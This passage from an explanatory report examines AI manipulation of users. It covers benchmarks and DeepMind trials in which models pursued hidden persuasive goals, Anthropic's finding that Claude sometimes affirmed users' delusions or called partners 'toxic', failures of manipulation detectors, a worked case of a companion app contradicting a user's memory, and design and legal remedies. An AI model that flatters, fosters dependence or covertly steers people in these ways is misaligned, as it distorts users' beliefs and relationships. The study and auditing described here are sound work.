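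Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged more than 30 points out of a possible 150, clearly above the other nine models. All four rank highly for general ability, but so does GPT-5.4, which scored much lower, so a capable model isn't necessarily manipulative. The most common strategies were excessive empathy or flattery, pretending to share the user's goals, and posing as neutral while steering the user. None of the models flatly denied what a user remembered or knew to be true. The team suggests that safety training penalises such obvious tactics and leaves subtler ones in place.

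These scores don't show how often the models manipulate people in ordinary use. The researchers gave each model a hidden target and a description of the user's weaknesses, and told it never to mention the target. They told the judge not to give zeros lightly and to count even one extra empathetic sentence if the model had planned it as a tactic. The judge could read the model's private reasoning, which real users and many auditors can't see.

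People agreed with the judge only moderately. Fourteen annotators scored 1,680 of the conversations, and after the researchers adjusted for how harshly each annotator scored, the correlation with the judge was 0.459. The true correlation is almost certainly not zero, but the judge's scores account for only about a fifth of the variation in people's scores (0.459² ≈ 0.21). Yue and colleagues nevertheless call the result strong evidence that the judge is reliable.

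The benchmark is also meant to measure whether the manipulation worked. The judge's rating of how well the simulated user resisted had a correlation of about −0.89 with the total manipulation score. But the same judge gave both scores after reading the same conversation, so a conversation it rated as sinister overall could easily get a high score for manipulation and a low one for resistance. The researchers had also told the simulated user to waver 30 to 60 per cent of the time when the model targeted a weakness. The result therefore partly reflects these instructions and is not good evidence about people.

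The most useful finding for developers may be how much the instructions matter. Telling DeepSeek-V3.2 to be objective and to respect the user's autonomy lowered its average score for encouraging dependence by 1.41 points and for emotional blackmail by 1.03. Adding pressure to steer users or keep them talking raised the two scores by 0.70 and 0.36. The same changes barely affected how well GPT-5.4's simulated users resisted. An auditor should therefore ask for the product's actual system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives a model, and test the model with it.

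### Google DeepMind's trials

Researchers have to test manipulation on people to find out whether it works. Akbulut and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies with 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, covering public policy, finance and health.

Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy studies, they rated their support for a proposal, such as letting the police use live facial recognition. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. In health, they chose between two invented food supplements, one stronger and the other with fewer side effects.

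The researchers then randomly assigned participants to one of three groups. Two groups talked with the model for at least five turns. In one, the researchers instructed the model to use specific manipulative cues in pursuit of a hidden goal, such as winning support for the proposal. In the other, they gave it a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate, and told it not to deceive people or make things up. The third group read a set of flip cards that also favoured one side. Afterwards, everyone gave their opinion again and could act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their payment.

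The table shows how many people moved towards the side the model or the cards favoured. People who started out neutral or on that side count as "strengthened" if they moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale. People who started on the other side count as "switched" if they crossed the midpoint. The percentages come from the published counts.

| | Flip cards | Hidden goal only | Told to manipulate |
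|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: switched | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance: strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: switched | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health: strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: switched | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The judge searched the policy conversations for the eight cues. It found at least one in 30.3 per cent of replies when the model had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8 per cent when it had only a hidden goal. A model can therefore produce these cues without anyone asking for them. Despite the difference in cues, people's opinions changed by similar amounts in both groups, and by more than the opinions of people who read the cards.

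The extra cues may still have had an effect. Among people who started on the other side, the difference was about 3 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly −3 to 10. The instruction to manipulate could therefore have switched as many as one more person in ten, or none.

In the other two domains, the instruction did clearly affect some results. It strengthened more people's opinions in finance, and it both strengthened and switched more people's opinions in health. However, the judge didn't search those conversations, so the cues may not have caused these differences.

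On health, the result was reversed for the model with only a hidden goal. It strengthened the opinions of 50 per cent of people, compared with 58 per cent for the cards. It also got fewer people to switch, though that difference could be due to chance. Participants found the health chatbot more repetitive and less knowledgeable than the others, and the team suggests that the model's built-in caution about health may have made it duller to talk to.

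The cards also varied by topic. The health cards took the form of comments from people who had tried the supplements, and they strengthened 58 per cent of opinions. The finance cards presented analysts' arguments and strengthened only 17 per cent. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the model was most effective in finance, but they acknowledge that weak cards could explain part of its advantage there. When the model was told to manipulate, it strengthened a larger share of opinions in health than in finance.

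Comparing the model with the cards also doesn't isolate the effect of manipulation. The model could answer questions and offer sound arguments, which may be why people found it more convincing. The team therefore calls its measure "persuasive efficacy." Comparing the two versions of the model is a better test of what manipulation adds, although the instructions may also have changed things other than the cues.

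In policy and finance, talking with the model affected people's opinions more than their actions. In the policy studies, 34 per cent of those who read the cards signed a petition, compared with 39 and 40 per cent of those who talked with the model. In finance, talking with the model raised the share who staked a small bonus on their investment plan from 52 per cent to 60 or 62 per cent. Talking with the model had no clear effect on donations or on whether people gave up money for a supplement.

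The relationship between cues and success varied by cue. People whose conversations contained appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change their opinions, while those whose conversations disparaged an outside group or cast doubt on other sources were more likely to. These are correlations. The model may have tried guilt mainly on people who were already resisting, which would make guilt look less effective than it is.

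The participants also misjudged the policy chatbot's neutrality. It argued for one side throughout, but they gave it average ratings of 3.5 to 3.7 out of 5 for being balanced and objective.

Results in India differed from those in Britain and the United States in 22 of 24 statistical comparisons. In policy and health, Indian participants were more likely to take action, such as signing a petition or giving up part of their payment, even though fewer of them strengthened their opinions. Britain and the United States showed no clear difference from each other in 7 of 12 comparisons.

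These comparisons don't establish that the model manipulates people in India more effectively, because they combined all three groups, including people who only read cards. Indian participants also considered different policies and received different payments. They may be more willing to sign petitions, or use a 100-point scale differently. Akbulut and colleagues draw the safer conclusion that a company can't test a model in one country and assume that the results apply in another.

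### Can a transcript show whether someone changed their mind?

Other experiments also suggest that a hidden goal can matter more than recognisable tactics. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 233 people. According to *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), those whose AI system had a hidden manipulative aim shifted towards harmful options in financial and emotional decisions. The hidden aim alone worked nearly as well as a set of explicit psychological strategies.

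The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, studied political persuasion in large trials, reported in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). According to Akbulut and colleagues, the amount of factual information in a model's replies mattered more in these trials than the model's size or how closely it tailored its arguments to the person. Tailoring had only a small effect.

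A model with a hidden goal can present only the facts that serve that goal. A judge that looks for appeals to guilt, fear and urgency won't flag an accurate list of reasons to buy a pension that is wrong for the user. To catch this, an auditor who knows about pensions has to check what the model left out.

In a study called PUPPET, Shen and colleagues (not the team that studied chatbot addiction) tested whether existing detectors can measure how much people change their minds. They recruited 1,035 people in Britain and the United States. Each person picked an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100. They then talked with GPT-4o for five to ten turns and rated the statement again. The groups differed in whether the model had a harmful hidden aim, a benevolent hidden aim or none, and in whether it used the person's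 profile.

The team then had GPT-4o score every conversation using instructions from earlier research on detecting manipulation, deception and unethical persuasion. Almost none of the scores correlated with how far people's ratings had moved, with coefficients between −0.05 and 0.04. The exception was a general rating of how persuasive the model had been, which correlated only weakly, at 0.137.

As Shen and colleagues point out, the detectors may still be good at finding manipulative language, which is what their designers intended. An attempt to manipulate someone can fail, or can annoy them so that they move in the opposite direction.

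The team next asked four language models to read each conversation and predict the person's final rating. The predicted and actual changes in rating correlated at between 0.38 and 0.46. GPT-4o did best, with an average error of about 14 points. Adding information about the person's background and personality usually made little difference.

This is a real improvement, but the comparison overstates it. The models had access to each person's starting rating, and the detectors didn't. Someone who starts at 95 can rise by only 5 points but can fall by 95, so the starting rating alone helps predict the change. The models also predicted the direction of the change, whereas the main test of the detectors used only its size. Researchers would need to compare these predictions with ones based only on the starting rating to find out how much the conversation itself contributes.

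The remaining errors are also large. GPT-4o's root-mean-square error, a measure that gives extra weight to large mistakes, was 20 points. Predicting the average change for everybody would have given an error of about 22, the standard deviation of the changes. A company might use predictions like GPT-4o's to decide which conversations to examine first, but they are far too inaccurate to establish that a particular person was influenced.

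PUPPET measured opinions immediately after one conversation and avoided high-stakes subjects. The changes may have faded by the next day, and people might react differently when the decision matters more.

### What Anthropic found in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked at what happens when people bring a model their own problems, which nobody in these experiments had done. It analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic.

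The study looked for what it calls disempowerment, which partly overlaps with manipulation. An interaction disempowers someone if it makes their beliefs less accurate, their value judgements less their own, or their actions less consistent with their values. This can happen without manipulative tactics. If Ines asks Claude for a message ending her friendship with Tom and sends it unchanged, the message may not reflect what she really wants, even if Claude did exactly what she asked.

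To protect users' privacy, language models did most of the reading. A small one removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger one rated the potential for each kind of disempowerment in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also looked for conditions that might make harm more likely, such as emotional attachment to Claude or a personal crisis. The software then grouped similar conversations and summarized each group, so the researchers could study common patterns without reading individual chats.

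Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorting someone's view of reality, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Claude might, for example, confirm a user's delusion that the government was plotting against them. Users were severely vulnerable in more conversations, about one in 300. Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with the same rates and 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with a severe risk of distorting reality and 300,000 with a severely vulnerable user.

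The risk depended heavily on the subject. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of disempowerment, against less than 1 per cent of those about software. Software accounted for about 40 per cent of all conversations, so an overall average would understate the risk in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. An auditor of a companion app should expect rates closer to those for relationships.

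Claude distorted reality mostly by agreeing too readily with what the user already believed, or by expressing certainty about things it couldn't know. It rarely made something up. The most common subject was what another person was thinking or feeling. In some of the severe conversations about romantic relationships, Claude called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave, after hearing only one side. This is close to what Ines's sister fears, except that users mostly asked for these verdicts, and they seldom questioned them.

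In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply.

In the same sample, the rates rose between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly from about June 2025. New Claude models came out around that time, but the rise was gradual, and the people who gave ratings may also have changed. The researchers don't attribute the rise to any one cause.

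### What the transcripts leave out

Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm because a transcript seldom shows what happened next, but they did find signs of actual harm. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief. Some of them acted on it, for example by confronting someone they thought was conspiring against them. In another 0.018 per cent, users seemed to have taken an action that went against their own values. Some had sent a message Claude wrote for them and came back to say they regretted it.

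These figures are probably too low. Someone who regrets a message may never tell the chatbot, and most people who had adopted a false belief showed no sign of doubting it. The study found no clear cases of someone taking on a value judgement that wasn't their own, but such a person would have little reason to mention it.

But a transcript can't show that Claude caused the belief. The user may have held it for years or got it from a friend. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show what these people would have believed or done without Claude. Users may also exaggerate or invent things, and the people they complain about can't give their side.

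More than 95 per cent of the ratings were within one level of a human's rating, but this is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A judge that rated every conversation "mild" would pass unless the human had chosen "severe". The first filter also missed slightly more than 10 per cent of the conversations it should have kept. Sharma and colleagues describe their results as a broad picture, not precise estimates. Other companies' chatbots have different users and behave differently, so their rates may also be very different.

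### Why slow influence escapes the search

The study examined each conversation separately and did not follow users from one to the next. It could therefore completely miss an influence that builds up over many conversations, even if the judge never made a mistake.

Suppose Ines has 10 bad evenings in a month, and the app brings up Tom unprompted on 6 of them but on only 2 of the other 20 evenings. Each mention could be as harmless as "Have you heard from Tom?", so a judge that reads one conversation at a time should pass all eight. The problem is the timing. If the app had picked its eight evenings at random, there would be only about a 0.7 per cent chance that six or more were bad ones.

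Setting the judge to flag conversations more readily wouldn't help, because it would have to flag every friendly question about a friend, and almost all the alarms would be false. A search also works badly for things the app left out, such as Tom's apology. The judge can't detect that the apology is missing unless it has another record of what happened.

Short experiments can also miss slow influence. If each evening with the app lowers Ines's warmth towards Tom by 0.3 points out of 100, and these changes add up, she will be 9 points colder after 30 evenings. If people's ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, a month-long trial needs about 77 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change. A trial of a single conversation would need almost 70,000 per group. CogManip, DeepMind's trials and PUPPET all used single-session conversations, so they could easily miss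 an effect that matters after a month.

An auditor who suspects slow influence should ask users for permission to link their conversations. The judge can then answer simple factual questions about each one, such as whether the user was upset at the start, whether the app was the first to mention a friend, and how warmly the app responded to criticism of that friend. Judging these consistently is easier than judging whether a reply is manipulative, and the auditor can look for patterns in the answers across the linked conversations.

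As with the reward logs, one user's pattern proves little, so the auditor should combine the results for all users and check whether the app mentions friends more often on bad evenings. Even if it does, the reason may be innocent, since the app might ask about a friend because the user seems lonely. To find out how the mentions affect people, the auditor still needs a randomised trial with the mentions turned off for some users.

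## Checking one person's memories and feelings

Ines's sister thinks a companion app turned Ines against her friend Tom, but Ines thinks she has finally seen what he is like. Even if a trial with hundreds of users showed that the app makes people colder towards their friends on average, the app might not have affected Ines. To find out whether it did, they need evidence that doesn't depend on what Ines now remembers or feels, preferably from before her conversations with the app began.

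### Why introspection doesn't settle it

Memories aren't labelled with their origin, so people have to judge where each one came from, usually without noticing. Psychologists call this source monitoring. *Trained but still tricked* (Bücken, Riesthuis and colleagues, 2025) describes a leading theory, in which memories of real events tend to contain more sights, sounds and surroundings, while memories of imagined events tend to contain more traces of the person's own thinking. People use these differences as a rule of thumb, so they can mistake a vividly imagined scene for one they saw. They can also mistake something they heard from another person for their own experience.

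An experiment by Bücken and colleagues shows how unreliable these judgements can be. They gave participants, mostly students in Belgium, a list of 20 childhood events and asked which had happened to them. A week later, they sent each person five of the events and claimed that the person had confirmed all five, when the person had actually denied one, such as losing their swimming trunks in a pool. The next day, after another round of questions, the researchers revealed that one event was false and asked participants to pick it out.

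Of the 276 people who finished, 66 per cent correctly picked out the false event. The rest picked an event they had originally reported themselves, and were about as confident as those who were right (5.2 compared with 5.5 on an eight-point scale). Random guessing would have been right 20 per cent of the time, so people had some insight. But about three-quarters of them had not come to believe in the false event at all, which should have made it easy to spot.

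How specifically someone can name a source is a slightly better clue. *Individual differences in susceptibility to false memories for COVID-19 fake news* asked people about true and invented news stories. Those who claimed to remember some of each named more specific sources for the true stories (an average score of 1.79) than for the invented ones (1.15). The scores overlapped considerably, so a vague source is a reason to check a memory but not to reject it.

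A feeling is even harder to trace, because it has no details that Ines could compare with a record. Even in a task about moving dots, people in Glickman and Sharot's experiment misjudged which of two programs had influenced them more.

### Prompting people to consider the source

People can't look up where a memory came from, but they sometimes change their minds about it when someone asks them to consider its source. To test this, Oeberst, Wachendörfer and colleagues (2021) first implanted false childhood memories, as described in *Rich false memories of autobiographical events can be reversed*. The study had 52 participants, and the invented events included getting lost on holiday and being attacked by a dog, according to FernUniversität in Hagen's *Memories of Something That Never Happened* (2021). The participants' parents helped make the stories plausible and also supplied true ones.

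After three interviews, 27 per cent of participants had a false memory when the interviewers used little suggestion, and 56 per cent when they used a lot. The researchers then asked people to consider whether a memory might come from a photograph or a family story instead of their own experience. Later, a new interviewer explained that repeatedly trying to recall childhood events can create false memories. The rates fell to about 15 and 25 per cent, roughly where they had been after the first interview.

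The prompts removed memories more successfully than beliefs. In *Unringing the bell*, Greene, Ryan and colleagues (2024) report that around 60 per cent of people in the high-suggestion condition still accepted that the event had happened. A year later, long after the researchers had explained everything, 5 per cent had a false memory, but about a quarter still remembered or accepted the event. Some of these people may have been right, since parents forget things too. Greene and colleagues also cite evidence that belief affects behaviour more than memory does. If Ines stops picturing Tom leaving in silence but still believes that he did, she will probably keep avoiding him.

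The new interviewer may have contributed to the result, because people might find it easier to take back a story in front of someone who hadn't heard them tell it. In 2025, Wachendörfer and others reported replicating the findings of Oeberst and colleagues' study, and both prompts again reduced false memories without harming true ones.

However, Bücken and colleagues could not reduce false memories with a similar method. Before the last round of questions, they showed a randomly chosen half of their participants a video about the sources of memories and gave them three exercises in telling apart what they had seen, heard and imagined. Afterwards, 25.5 per cent of this group believed or remembered the false event, compared with 25.2 per cent of the control group.

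The training may have been too easy, or too much to take in. Bücken and colleagues also suggest that the false event was hard to doubt because it seemed to come from the participants themselves. A chatbot with stored notes could make a false claim hard to doubt for the same reason. If the app writes "you told me he never apologised", Ines may search her memory for other people who could have misled her and find nobody. To check the claim, she needs to see what she originally typed.

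### A checking procedure

The steps below start with the evidence that is easiest to spoil and end with the evidence that will last. Reading an old message can change what someone remembers, so Ines should write down her own account before she reads any.

1. Secure records that the app had no part in, such as texts, emails, receipts, photographs and diary entries. Those from before the first conversation are the most useful. A friend can collect them, or Ines can copy them without rereading them.
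2. Export the full chat history with dates, and copy any notes the app has stored about her. She should do this before deleting anything, and take screenshots if the app has no export function.
3. Write down what she remembers before reading either set of material. For each detail, she rates from 0 to 10 how sure she is that it happened and how clearly she can recall it. She also notes whether she thinks she saw it, heard it, worked it out or pictured it later.
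4. Find the first mention of each detail in the chats. Ines may have introduced it, or the app may have done so in a statement, a summary or a question.
5. Compare her account with the records, and rate her feelings separately. She rates her warmth towards Tom, and towards a friend the app rarely discussed, both before and after she sees the records.
6. Take a break from the app for a length of time she has chosen in advance, such as two weeks, and continue the ratings.
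7. Ask people who have nothing to gain from the answer. Her sister already blames the app and Tom wants his friend back, so a colleague would be a better choice. The questions should be open, and nobody should mention the app until the colleague has answered.

The ratings in the third step catch changes that a yes-or-no question would miss. *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood* reviews experiments in which suggestion made people more confident that an event had happened, but rarely moved them past the middle of the scale. They usually came to doubt the event less without coming to believe it had happened.

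The same steps work for checking a loyalty. If Ines insists on an insurer that the app recommends, she can write down her reasons, look for insurance quotes she got before she had the app, and find the chat where the app first recommended that insurer. She can then see whether her reasons match her own research or the app's wording.

A relative should not read the chats without the person's permission. If the person is in danger, or relies on the app during crises, a clinician should help straight away and plan any break from using it.

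### What the results would mean for Ines

Suppose that Ines follows these steps and finds the following.

| What Ines wrote from memory | Records outside the app | First mention in the chats |
|---|---|---|
| Tom cancelled the night before | His text, sent at 9.40 that night | Ines mentioned it on day 1 |
| He left the café without apologising | His text later that day, which begins "Sorry again" | Ines wrote on day 1 that he had apologised. On day 9, the app wrote in a summary that he hadn't |
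| He had cancelled on her twice before | Messages show that he cancelled once and she cancelled once | Ines claimed it on day 3, and the app agreed |
| He rolled his eyes when she mentioned the deposit | None | On day 12, the app asked whether he had looked annoyed, and Ines replied that he had rolled his eyes |

The evidence about the apology is unusually good. Ines knew about it on day 1, the app contradicted her on day 9, and her memory now matches the app's version. This doesn't prove that the app changed her memory, since she might have forgotten the apology anyway or her sister might have told the story the same way, but the app is the most likely explanation. If Ines had already left out the apology on day 1, the app could not have caused the mistake.

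She made the mistake about the earlier cancellations herself. The app may have made her more confident in it by agreeing, but she has no confidence rating from before day 3 to compare with her current one.

Nobody can tell from this material whether Tom rolled his eyes. The app's question may have led Ines to imagine it, or may have reminded her of something that happened. A memory that appears only after several conversations can be true or false. *Current state of 'lost in the mall'* describes a study in which 20 students recalled 83.8 per cent of true childhood events in a first interview and 91.9 per cent in a second, so they later remembered about half of the true events they had missed. Nobody recalled the invented event in the first interview, but 20 per cent described it in the second.

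Her feelings need to be checked separately from her memories. Suppose she rates her warmth towards Tom at 25 out of 100 before she sees the records and at 45 after she reads his text, while her rating of the other friend stays at 70. The false belief about the apology seems to account for some of her coldness, although she may also have raised the rating because she thought she ought to. The remaining coldness could come from the app's timing, from the ruined weekend, or from things about Tom that she is right to dislike.

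After the two-week break, Ines rates Tom at 50 and the other friend at 71. A change this small could be ordinary fluctuation, and quarrels often fade on their own. Even a large rise would only suggest that the app had been keeping her cold toward Tom, because there is no way to see how she would have rated him if she had kept using it. If her rating had not moved, the app could still have caused a change that lasts after she stops. The break is more useful for showing whether she can manage without the app and whom she turns to instead. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* recommends giving users clear ways out of manipulative conversations, but its experiment didn't test whether leaving reverses an effect.

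Finally, the colleague remembers that Ines spoke fondly of Tom until the spring and has hardly mentioned him since. This helps to date the change, but not to identify its cause, because the quarrel and the conversations with the app began at almost the same time. A memory of Ines complaining about Tom all winter would have been more informative, because the app could not have started complaints that came before the conversations.

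It would be fair to tell Ines that the app probably replaced her memory of the apology, that she made one mistake on her own, and that nobody knows how much of her remaining coldness comes from the app. Her sister was partly right, but the evidence does not support the sister's claim that the app ended the friendship.

### Warnings before and during a conversation

Ines would have had less to reconstruct if something had warned her at the time. A meta-analysis by Banas and Rains, which *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* used to plan its experiment, found that warnings help people resist persuasion, with average effects of about 0.35 to 0.43 standard deviations. If shifts in people's opinions have a standard deviation of 22 points on a 100-point scale, this is a difference of 8 or 9 points.

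A warning can also work after people have received false information. Bücken and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Blank and Launay in which telling people that they had been misinformed roughly halved the effect on their memory. But someone has to know that the information was false. General education about memory does not require that knowledge, but it seems to help less. In two experiments that Bücken and colleagues describe, people who watched an educational video answered 64 and 62 per cent of questions about misleading details correctly, while people who watched an unrelated video answered 59 and 56 per cent correctly.

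*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* tested warnings given to people while a chatbot was trying to manipulate them. The 488 American participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with eight statements, then picked a related question to discuss with the chatbot. The researchers had given the chatbot a harmful hidden aim, such as steering people towards high-risk decisions when they asked about managing money. Each participant sent it seven to ten messages.

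For 238 randomly chosen participants, a notice after the chatbot's third reply warned that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag under each manipulative reply labelled the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. These participants could click on a reply to see the relevant words highlighted, with an explanation of the tactic and its possible aim. They could also open a summary of the whole conversation. The other 250 participants talked with the same chatbot but saw no warnings.

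People without warnings moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's position on average, while people with warnings moved 3.3 points. After adjusting for the topic, the difference was 12.1 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 7.9 to 16.3. The paper describes this as a 78 per cent reduction, but the difference in points is more dependable. The researchers had steered people towards topics on which they had given low ratings, and unusually low ratings tend to rise a little when people answer again. Some of the movement in both groups may therefore have happened without the chatbot.

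The warnings also lowered people's trust in the chatbot's good intentions, which averaged 3.5 on a seven-point scale with warnings and 5.0 without. People who saw warnings were less inclined to follow its advice. They also became slightly more distrustful of other AI systems. After the researchers revealed the hidden aim to everyone, this group's agreement that AI assistants in general have users' best interests at heart had fallen from 4.6 to 4.2, while the other group's had hardly changed.

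Distrust was appropriate in this experiment because the chatbot was manipulative. The researchers didn't test the same warnings on an honest chatbot, so the results can't show whether people became better at recognising manipulation or just rejected anything that carried a warning. Some participants may also have reported less change because they didn't want to look gullible. The experiment lasted only one session, and people may learn to ignore warnings they see every day.

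Ines could not simply install this interface on her app, because it identified manipulative replies from the tactic the chatbot had to record before writing each one. When two of the researchers tried to identify the tactics in 100 replies from the text alone, they agreed only moderately, with scores between 0.35 and 0.49, where chance would give 0. A language model's agreement with them was between 0.01 and 0.11, so a warning system that relied on it would have been little better than tagging replies at random.

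Disclosure can also backfire. The paper cites research in which people who learned of an adviser's conflict of interest felt more pressure to follow advice they distrusted. Even when participants could see the tags, they continued without resistance in 40 per cent of their messages and questioned the chatbot's motives in fewer than 5 per cent.

### When the alarm is false

A warning about false memories is itself a suggestion and can damage true memories. Bücken and colleagues describe the "tainted truth" effect, in which people who received no misleading information but were warned about it become too suspicious and report less of what they saw. Indirect prompts about sources have usually avoided this problem. University of Portsmouth (2021) announced that Oeberst and colleagues' techniques correct false recollections without damaging true memories, though their paper's summary is slightly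 more cautious in one place, describing true memories as "less affected".

Telling someone outright that an event never happened is riskier. *External and internal influences yield similar memory effects* reviews evidence that such suggestions can weaken people's belief in an event even when they still recollect it. Sometimes the correction is right, as in Greene and colleagues' example of the psychologist Jean Piaget, who remembered his nanny fighting off a kidnapper when he was a child. He later learned that she had invented the story, but he could still picture the attack. Someone wrongly persuaded that a real event never happened could also be left with a clear image they no longer trust.

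The disputes over recovered memories show how much harm confident mistakes can do. Some therapists believed that their clients had repressed memories of childhood abuse and needed to retrieve them. *False memories in forensic psychology* recounts how these therapists used methods such as guided imagery and hypnosis, sometimes for years, and how experimental psychologists objected that the methods were highly suggestive. A false memory of abuse can destroy a family or put an innocent person in prison. Bücken and colleagues cite the case of Gregory Kelley, who was convicted in 2014 of sexually assaulting a four-year-old boy. The only evidence against him was the boy's testimony, which followed several leading interviews. Kelley was sentenced to 25 years in prison, and his conviction was not overturned until 2019.

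Dismissing a true memory can be just as harmful. Abuse often leaves no other evidence, so a court that wrongly treats a victim's memory as implanted may have nothing else to go on. Oeberst told FernUniversität in Hagen that when people come to believe only after years of therapy that a childhood event happened, a false memory is "not improbable". That is a good reason to look for other evidence, but her experiment can't show how many such memories are false. In Scientific American, Andrews and Brewin used their reanalysis of the shopping mall study to question claims in court that false memories are easy to implant. In that study, no participant recalled all six core details of the invented story.

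Anyone who wants to help Ines should therefore not announce a conclusion and then ask her to search her memory for support. It is safer to ask open questions, and to show her the records and let her compare them with her own account. A therapist who then works on her feelings about Tom can do so openly. *The dilemma of trauma-focused therapy* describes imagery rescripting, in which patients imagine a different course for a distressing memory. The therapist tells them when the imagining begins, whereas researchers who implant false memories hide what they are doing.

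People can also use accusations of AI manipulation to manipulate someone. Suppose a woman describes her partner's behaviour to a chatbot, comes to see it as controlling, and decides to leave. Her partner insists that the chatbot put the idea in her head. If she has a message to a friend, sent a year before she first used the chatbot, saying she was afraid to go home late, her fear did not start with the chatbot. Even without such a record, her partner's claim is unproven, and she doesn't have to disprove it before she leaves.

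## Limits set by product design, company policy and law

Ines could work out what her app had done only after it happened. Developers can act earlier, when they decide what to reward a model for, and companies and governments can restrict what reaches users. Researchers have tested few of these limits on real people.

### Changing what the model learns

The most direct step is to stop training models on users' approval or time spent in the app. This removes the incentive that led Williams and colleagues' chatbot to target susceptible users. But it doesn't seem to be enough, since ChatGPT was still sycophantic after OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update. The people who compare replies for training may also prefer agreeable ones, which would bring the same incentive back.

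The company also needs something else to reward, such as users' answers a week later about whether a conversation helped them. However, a model can learn to influence those answers too, as in Carroll and colleagues' example of Alice, who ended up satisfied with a bad diet.

Another approach is to penalise the model for changing what people want or feel. In simplified form, each reply would get the score

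approval − λ × shift,

where the shift is the estimated difference between how the user will feel with the app and without it, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose that a reply criticising a friend earns 5 points for approval and shifts the user's feelings by 3, while a neutral reply earns 4 and shifts them by 0.5. Without a penalty, the criticism wins by 5 to 4. If λ is 1, the neutral reply wins by 3.5 to 2.

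The evidence for penalizing shifts in users' preferences comes from Carroll and colleagues' simulated recommender, which got somewhat less engagement but served users' original tastes much better. A chatbot's developer would find these shifts harder to estimate and would probably need long trials with real users. If the estimate missed slow changes, the model could learn to cause them. The penalty would also discourage changes that users want, so the developer would have to exempt goals that users set for themselves, such as making up with a friend.

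### Changing the product

The limit with the best evidence is letting people end a conversation freely. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, people left sooner after a neutral reply to their goodbye than after any of the manipulative replies. A company can therefore reduce the pressure to stay by changing only how its AI replies to goodbyes.

Letting users see and edit an app's stored notes about them could help with false claims about the past. Each note should appear beside the user's own words and the date. Ines would then have seen that she mentioned Tom's apology on day 1, which the app's summary contradicted on day 9. The app should also keep earlier versions of its notes, because a correction could otherwise erase the evidence of an error. The main argument for this feature is that people are bad at judging where their memories come from. The feature will not help people who never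 open the notes page, and it can't reveal a change in feeling that involved no false claim.

Companies can also warn users before they withdraw a companion or change its personality. In July 2026, two of China's largest AI apps gave ten days' notice before removing personas that users had built. Some users still grieved, according to Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026). Without a comparison group, we can't tell whether the notice helped. A company could test whether longer notice helps by randomly assigning users either ten days or two months, and letting them keep the old version until the deadline.

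Break reminders are easier to add, but a lot of use never triggers them. China requires one after two hours of continuous use. Someone who talks to an app for 90 minutes every evening spends 45 hours a month on it without seeing the reminder.

Finally, companies can give auditors access to their logs. Besides transcripts, auditors need to know which model and system prompt produced each reply, what the company trained the model to maximise, and when the app offered users something to buy. Companies can protect privacy by removing names and asking each user's permission before linking their conversations together. Most of the tests for hidden timing depend on these logs, though giving auditors access doesn't prevent manipulation by itself.

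### What companies test before release

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. As King explains, the company recently added an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation. It covers models that someone could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in direct conversation, in ways that could lead to severe harm. The company's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) treats harmful manipulation as one of four main risk areas, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity and automated AI research.

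King names Gemini 3 Pro among the models tested for harmful manipulation but does not say whether it reached the threshold. Even a model well below the threshold could be unsafe in a companion app, because the threshold concerns misuse that leads to severe harm, and a companion app could slowly turn people against their friends without anyone misusing it. The company's trials also lasted only one session.

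Google DeepMind decides for itself whether a model has reached a threshold. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), Frontier Risk welcomes the latest version of the framework, from April 2026, but criticises its reliance on internal judgement and limited external accountability. King's team has at least published the materials for its human trials, so outsiders can repeat the trials.

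In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of dangers tracked under its safety framework. That October, it announced that it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. Anthropic's reports on the models it released in late 2025 include tests for sycophancy and for encouraging users' delusions. Both companies' tests mainly examine a model's replies, so they measure how likely the model is to manipulate people or foster reliance. To measure the effect on users, the companies would have to follow people over time.

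### The EU's ban on harmful manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, bans some forms of manipulation outright. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, the ban applies only if four conditions hold and a plausible causal link connects the last three:

1. A company places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
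2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
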